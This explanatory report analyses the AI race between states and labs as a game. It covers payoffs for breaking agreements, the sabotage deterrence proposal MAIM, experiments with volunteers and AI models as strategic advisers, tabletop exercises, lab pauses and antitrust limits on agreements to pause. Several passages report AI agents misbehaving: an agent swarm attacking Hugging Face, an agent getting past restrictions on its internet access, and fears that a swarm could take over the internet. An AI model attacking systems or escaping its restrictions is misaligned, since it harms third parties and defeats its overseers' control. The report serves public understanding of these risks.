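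The payoff assigned to the loser matters more. Aarne and Petrie give the loser of a race 0, the same as in a catastrophe, but concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A better outcome for the loser makes cheating more attractive because a defector who loses the race is less badly off. If the loser gets L, the defector's expected payoff is (1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L]. The next table uses their other values and an assumed P(W|D) of 0.55 for quick detection and 0.85 for slow detection. Cheating is the better choice whenever the result is above 1.

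| Detection | Cheat's payoff if L = 0 | If L = 0.5 | If L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, P(W\|D) = 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Slow, P(W\|D) = 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

Quick detection still narrowly protects the agreement when losing is worth half as much as cooperation, but not when losing is worth 0.8 times as much. In the second case, an open race from a level start is worth about 1.04 times as much as cooperation to each side, so both prefer racing to the agreement and the game is a deadlock.

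The model also covers the decision to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might sign, but by their main figures it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, more than the agreement. It would sign if P(doom) were above about 17%, or if the weaker country offered concessions that raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

Chips that only report breaches of an agreement leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so the agreement's collapse could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules make cheating harder, but a state that finds a way around them gains a larger advantage because its rival's chips are still restricted.

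### Resuming the race

The simplest way to punish a breach is to resume racing, because this needs no new institution or weapon. The main weakness of this punishment is that it also hurts the side that imposes it. That side would still prefer mutual restraint to a renewed race, so it may forgive the breach, and a rival that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

Permanent retaliation also means that one mistake can end an agreement. If monitoring produced a false alarm in 2% of months, two parties that never cheated would still have a 38% chance of losing their agreement within two years. Aarne and Petrie note that a real breach would also be hard to recover from, since one secret data centre suggests there may be others. They propose the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to restore trust.

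A temporary punishment leaves room for this, but it must last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. With T at 10, R at 6 and P at 4, a cheat gains 4 in each undetected period and loses 2 in each period of punishment. Even for a very patient player, the punishment must last at least twice as long as the cheating went undetected. A breach hidden for six months would require a year of racing, which could cause the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

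### Economic penalties

Economic penalties make a breach less profitable without requiring anyone to build dangerous systems. A penalty worth 3 per period would lower the cheat's payoff after discovery from 4 to 1. With a six-period lag before discovery, cooperation would then require a δ of 0.87 instead of 0.93. Governments can also match a penalty to the size of the breach and lift it when the other side complies again.

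Penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, however, because it loses trade too. Some are possible only if the countries already trade with each other. A state can't threaten to cut off chip sales, for example, if it has already stopped selling chips. Penalties also work only while the offender depends on others, and a government that expects its secret project to give it a decisive lead will not expect the penalty to last.

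### Sabotage

Sabotage could stop a project before it produces such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The attacks could escalate from covert interference with training to cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by pre-emption, unlike nuclear mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation. States would attack a project because they saw it as an imminent threat, so they would not need to survive a first strike. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, the threat of sabotage lowers P(W|D).

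Sabotage is also a way to defect. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play therefore has the opposite effect from the one tit for tat might suggest. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

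Root's result shows a problem for MAIM. A state can sabotage a reckless project to protect itself or a compliant one to get ahead, and the victim may not be able to tell which motive the state had. An agreement that allowed sabotage as punishment would have to make clear what justified it.

Critics doubt that anyone could draw that line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger and that AI development has no equivalent. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training. A foreign government would know even less. MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat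 of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In reply to the demand for a precise line, Hendrycks and Khoja say that one trigger is clear enough: a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help. They argue that vague threats can work too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a state that it was approaching the limit. This is a fair answer, but there may be too little time for a warning to work. One critic they cite thinks that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, which would allow a warning to have some effect.

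MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of compute in data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities and leave more time to respond. But the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of AI.

The second dispute is whether sabotage would work. A state could hide a project, move it underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this difficult, because frontier data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat, and hardening them would take money and time away from research. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American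 and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A few exercises cannot establish how states would behave, but they suggest that a state might keep racing despite sabotage.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that even fully effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its AI project, because the state would lose about as much by stopping as by having the project destroyed. This objection is strongest when one country simply orders another to stop. Under a joint agreement, a state that holds back gets its rival's restraint in return, and it would lose that by cheating. Deterring a state without that benefit would require threatening more than its AI project, which is the kind of punishment MIRI considers most likely to escalate.

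The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that an attack on AI infrastructure might look like the start of a larger war, because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM's basic threat is not credible, given how little either country could do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, since frightened states would consider sabotage anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise count preventive war among the risks of racing. This defence works against someone who favours an unrestrained race, but it is weaker against someone who favours inspections and economic penalties, because a policy of preparing attacks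 could make those harder to negotiate.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow an American lead. He reaches this by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how a threat can look plausible at every step and still probably fail.

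Delaney also finds that MAIM conflicts with ordinary security. Someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might advise labs not to adopt the strongest protection against hackers, so that rival states could watch their projects and disable them without missiles. The weaker protection would also make the model weights easier to steal.

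## What do people and AI models do when they play the race?

Predictions about how labs and governments would respond to a threat or a broken agreement are mostly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the AI race to see what usually happens. Researchers have instead watched people and AI models play simplified versions of it. Paid volunteers chose the riskier option more than half the time, even when they could lose everything they had won. AI models asked for advice ranged from nearly always recommending restraint to almost never recommending it.

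### An experiment with paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices, progress and risk. From the fifth round on, the race could end at random, and its expected length was nine rounds.

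The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings from the race. Losers faced no such risk. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players also earned a few points in each round: 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against Safe (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P), 1 if both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe against Unsafe (S). On their own, these payoffs make a deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. With the prize and the setback included, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points, made up of half the prize and one point for each of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 68(1 −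 p), where p is the maximum risk, so they do worse than the safe pair once p is above about 13%. The next table applies the same formulas to players who never change their choice, and adds a 30% risk that the experiment did not include.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
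| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If players had to choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep that choice for the whole race, none of the three groups would have faced a prisoner's dilemma. But players could switch between rounds, which restored the temptation to cheat. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. This would raise the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103 and leave the rival with 8.6.

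From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The higher figure at 10% is weak evidence that risk matters, because the researchers added that group later and its members had a different background. For example, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group that played at 60% risk. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

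The rival's previous choice was a better guide to a player's next choice. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The size of this effect is uncertain. For players who had just chosen Safe, the estimate was 1.9 times in a more detailed analysis but only 1.3 times in another that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, and the lower estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

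The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one analysis, which was barely significant, and 27% higher odds in another, which was not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

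They also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. At a maximum risk of 90%, nearly all the simulated players came to start with Safe and then copy their rival, so Unsafe choices almost disappeared. The human players were far less careful, and the simulation came close to matching them only when it included a lot of random behaviour. The simulated players were also cautious partly because only winners could suffer a setback, which meant that players did better by staying half a step behind a reckless rival. Staying behind would be no protection in a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

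### AI models as advisers

A minister or chief executive deciding whether to hold back might ask an AI model for advice. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas to see what advice they would give. The researchers started with the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties making strategic choices, matched them to games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, wrote stories based on them and discarded those it judged unrealistic or unclear. The benchmark therefore depends heavily on one model's idea of a dilemma, and that model was also among the 15 tested. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game and agreed on 26.

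In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

Each model read both sides' versions of a story separately and chose an action for each side. Cobben and colleagues then checked whether the two choices together produced the highest combined payoff. They did in 61% of cases overall, but the models differed widely:

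| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A model with a low score in the prisoner's dilemma may still be giving reasonable advice, since a state that holds back alone gets its worst outcome. The stag hunt scores are more troubling because, if the AI race is a stag hunt, an adviser who recommends racing could cause a race that states could have avoided. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the textbook pattern, defecting in most prisoner's dilemmas and cooperating in most stag hunts. GPT-5.2 instead cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where a rival could exploit it, than in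 the stag hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation.

Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories also lowered the share of jointly best outcomes, by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The drop was 15 to 30 points for some models, including those in the GPT-5 family, while results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with no story, the models defected about 91% of the time. An analyst who reduces a negotiation to a table of payoffs before consulting a model may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the situation in words.

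Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that an institution, such as a mediator or a contract, was in place to help the two sides cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In games of chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with non-binding messages, because a model that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. The mediator's success is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers simply told the models that both sides trusted the mediator, while the United States and China would first have to find one they both trusted.

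Military and intelligence organisations are already interested in using such models. Cobben and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that the commander of the US Eighth Army was looking to generative AI to inform how he leads. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes war games in which people play with or against characters run by language models. The aim is to learn how analysts and AI can work together, a more limited use than letting a model set policy.

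If governments relied on models for strategic advice, the combination of models would matter as much as the quality of each. If the models gave the same advice as in the autonomous weapons story, a state advised by Claude Opus 4.5 would accept limits while one advised by Grok 4.1 Fast built up its forces. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of jointly best outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average than when a model played itself, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A government with access to a rival's model could also put thousands of test questions to it. The answers might reassure the government that its rival would be told to hold back, or give it an opportunity to exploit that advice.

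These scores apply only to the models tested and will soon be out of date. Google and xAI withdrew Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the least cooperative models, before the researchers could repeat those tests.

### Experts playing labs and governments

In a strategy exercise, players can negotiate, form alliances and try moves the designers never considered. The best-documented exercise on the AI race is Intelligence Rising. Teams play states such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop transformative AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It began in 2018 as a loosely structured role-play and later gained firmer rules.

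In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 facilitated games played over four years. They report that races tended to be destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align. Two-player models usually leave out this last problem because they treat a country and its labs as one player.

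These findings don't show how likely any outcome is. They are the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, and the same small group designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results. The choice of players probably matters too, and a group of generals or investors might have played very differently. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written after the first 30 games, describes the intended audience as people and organisations involved in AI strategy and policy, or hoping to be. People who spend several hours thinking about AI risk are likely to take it more seriously than a typical minister or chief executive. One stated purpose of role-play was to promote "shared visions for beneficial AI", which may have encouraged players to look for agreement.

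The instructions can affect the outcome even more than the players do. One participant in two sessions of another AI tabletop exercise saw opposite outcomes. In the first, the players assumed an unusually worried and competent US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI, and humanity survived easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, the other main players behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality, and the AI systems won easily. The participant noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions prove little, but they show how much the result can depend on which government the organisers make cautious.

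MIRI's exercises often led to sabotage instead of a pause. Organisers of such exercises choose different rules, players and starting assumptions, so nobody can combine their results to estimate how often rivals cooperate.

### From a game to a real race

A single exercise can still reveal a problem that a plan has overlooked, such as a company refusing to follow its government's agreement, provided the same move would be possible in reality. The experiment with volunteers, who were strangers competing for £2, suggests that rivals may copy each other's risky choices even without any history of hostility.

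The small prize makes it harder to predict how cautious real decision-makers would be. A volunteer who gambles with £2 might not gamble with a company or a country, but a government that feared domination by its rival would be under far more pressure to race than anyone on Prolific. Because only the winner could suffer a setback, the game also lacked the shared danger that might persuade both sides to stop. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private risk, while many real safety failures harm other people.

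These exercises are also much shorter than a real race. The volunteers finished the study in about 20 minutes, and a game of Intelligence Rising fits years of development into a few hours. Real leaders have longer to build trust, consult experts and set up inspections, but they also face elections, impatient investors and staff who may resign in protest. A player acting as president can sign a treaty without Senate approval.

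Tests of AI models have an advantage here, because the tested model can be the same one an official consults. The main uncertainty is how it would respond to a long conversation, secret intelligence or an official who had already decided what to do. Cobben and colleagues tested models only as advisers, and a model with the authority to act for a government might behave differently.

The most useful experiment for an agreement on AI would let players hide their moves. Fernández Domingos and Han showed each player the other's choice after every round, so a player who cheated had at most one round before the rival could respond. Their experiment therefore cannot show how long people would keep cooperating with a rival whose moves they could not see.

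## Why do competing labs not slow down, and may they agree to?

Frontier labs see much less of what their rivals are doing than the volunteers who raced for £2, who could see each other's last move. A lab that slows down alone could also lose customers, researchers and investors. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. American antitrust law lets a company do that on its own, but an agreement between rivals to do it might be illegal.

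### What a lab loses by slowing down

Leads at the frontier are short, so even a brief delay can erase much of a lab's advantage. In his essay of 30 November, summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the top American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead in half.

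*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what a company may gain from such a lead. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch. It can also secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Competition for researchers is fierce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one engineer away from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Followers have advantages too, since they can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore treat a first-mover advantage as an assumption and expect less corner-cutting if that advantage proves weak.

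Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs of the game.

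| Factor | What changes | Example among labs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab thinks the other is more likely to hold back | Labs let outsiders inspect their work |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | S rises | A lab that slows down alone keeps most of its customers |
| Low advantage | T falls | Customers avoid a lab that cuts corners |
| Shared downside | P falls | Labs come to see an unrestrained race as more dangerous |

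Trust is not enough if the other factors are unfavourable, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab gains by racing even against a rival it trusts. In the example with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if customers punished a lab for being less careful than its rival, T might fall from 3 to 1.5. A lab would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was at least 67% likely to do the same. If a lab that slowed down alone also lost less, so that S rose from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would fall to 50%.

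In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, labs are more tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Askell and colleagues agree, and add that a lab that underestimates the danger makes cooperation harder, because more careful labs fear what it might build if it gets ahead.

### How competition entered the labs' safety rules

In its charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, "value-aligned" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This would remove the fear of coming second, at least for the lab that received the help. But Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter has no measurable test for which projects qualify or how close to AGI they must be.

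The labs assume competition in their later rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy for handling increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

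The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but one careless competitor could still cause a careful lab to lower its standards.

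By June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It argued that a lab pausing alone would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation it thought necessary. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, a lab that waits for proof of its rivals' restraint does not cooperate first, and if every lab waits, nobody slows down.

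### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and other company founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed, including that the industry wanted Washington to stop work the labs could stop themselves. The signatories had already answered this in the letter, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Signing required little of them and did not commit their employers to anything an outsider could check.

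OpenAI's pauses were more substantial. In July, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. In late September, after another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime, including Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pauses show that a lab will slow down somewhat when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for the common good, because a company whose agents escape has its own reasons to stop. Outsiders also relied largely on OpenAI's own account of what it had paused.

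Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The reasons he gave were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

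His plan had three steps. Each lab would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all expressed support the same day. Altman went furthest and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces. His promise matched a rival's commitment, and evaluators can make other promises easier to check, but admitting them does not in itself slow development. According to thezvi, neither lab has in practice provided full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

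The US president, Donald Trump, rejected a slowdown. The blogger Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, however, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nearly all the leading American labs accepted the same terms, and an auditor could in principle check whether they comply. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and those terms do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

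### The proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security, safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and barred each new model from capability research for its first 14 days.

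Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the labs are. It probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects made up for some of the lost time. Investors did not seem alarmed. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

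The delay is also hard to check. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. The company already mentioned a delay of more than a month there, and a false statement would expose it to legal action. The 14-day rule is even harder to verify, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work.

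Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and these limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. The statement did not include a delay to match Anthropic's.

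OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity. It has published its own figures, which gave competitors sensitive information. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because OpenAI calculates them from internal code. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

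The labs kept releasing models while they called for limits. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a Freedom Bunker article that is hostile to Amodei's plan. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a lab can sell a finished model while delaying the next one, but these show that both companies were still competing for customers.

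### Can a leading lab slow the race?

Amodei's answer to the dilemma is the "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a leading lab's good practices. He says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In Askell and colleagues' terms, this is a way to raise the payoff for careful development. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

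OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a better example, because anyone could see one lab follow another within a day. It also suggests that practices spread most easily when they require little sacrifice. A lab that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and convenience, but a lab that delays a training run could lose the lead.

Anthropic has sometimes given up part of a lead by delaying a release. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2026 it held back Mythos from February to June, and he later estimated that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anyone could see that the models were not on sale, but the company had delayed their release, not their development.

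The main objection to this strategy, which Amodei concedes, is that a lab in the lead also speeds up its competitors. He also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a lab that is not in front, and thezvi uses this to argue that Anthropic could spread good practices from second place or a tie for first. Another critic, Liron Shapira, argues that a company known for its fear of AI makes building AI look acceptable for everyone (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast the other labs would have gone without Anthropic.

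The charge of regulatory capture concerns both the motives for seeking regulation and its effects. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out.

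Albergotti replies that Clark and Amodei really believe what they say about the dangers. That may be true, but sincere people can also propose rules that happen to protect their company, so the content of the proposals is better evidence. Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from regulation would usually ask for the opposite on both points. His proposed waiting period would also fall first on frontier labs, giving others time to catch up. The charge is stronger against his proposals for audits, risk reports and resident evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one.

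### Why an agreement on pace might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between companies under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are normally illegal per se. If carmakers agreed to build fewer cars, buyers would have less choice and pay more. An agreement between labs to train or release fewer models would be similar in form, even if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

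Felstead applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other labs are told to pause similar work until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pauses.

| Arrangement | What the labs promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each decides for itself under public pressure. | Low, because there is no agreement |
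| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to have their models tested, report failures and pause. | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. | Lower, but one lab's failure still stops work at others |
| Legal requirement | Nothing. A law obliges them to stop. | Largely removed |

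The features that would make a pause reliable are also the most likely to cause legal trouble. A firm commitment, a duty to notify competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help to prove in court that an agreement existed. Under antitrust law, a lab is therefore free to hold back alone, which exposes it to the sucker's payoff of slowing down while its rivals continue, but it takes a legal risk if it makes the kind of agreement that could protect it.

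A court might still be lenient. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or in industries such as college sports, where competitors must agree on some rules to have a product. But the rule of reason might not help the labs much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks AI labs could have a better case, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But no lab can be sure in advance that a court would agree, and companies that lose may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

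The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. ETV Bharat reports that they also accept the companies' right to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

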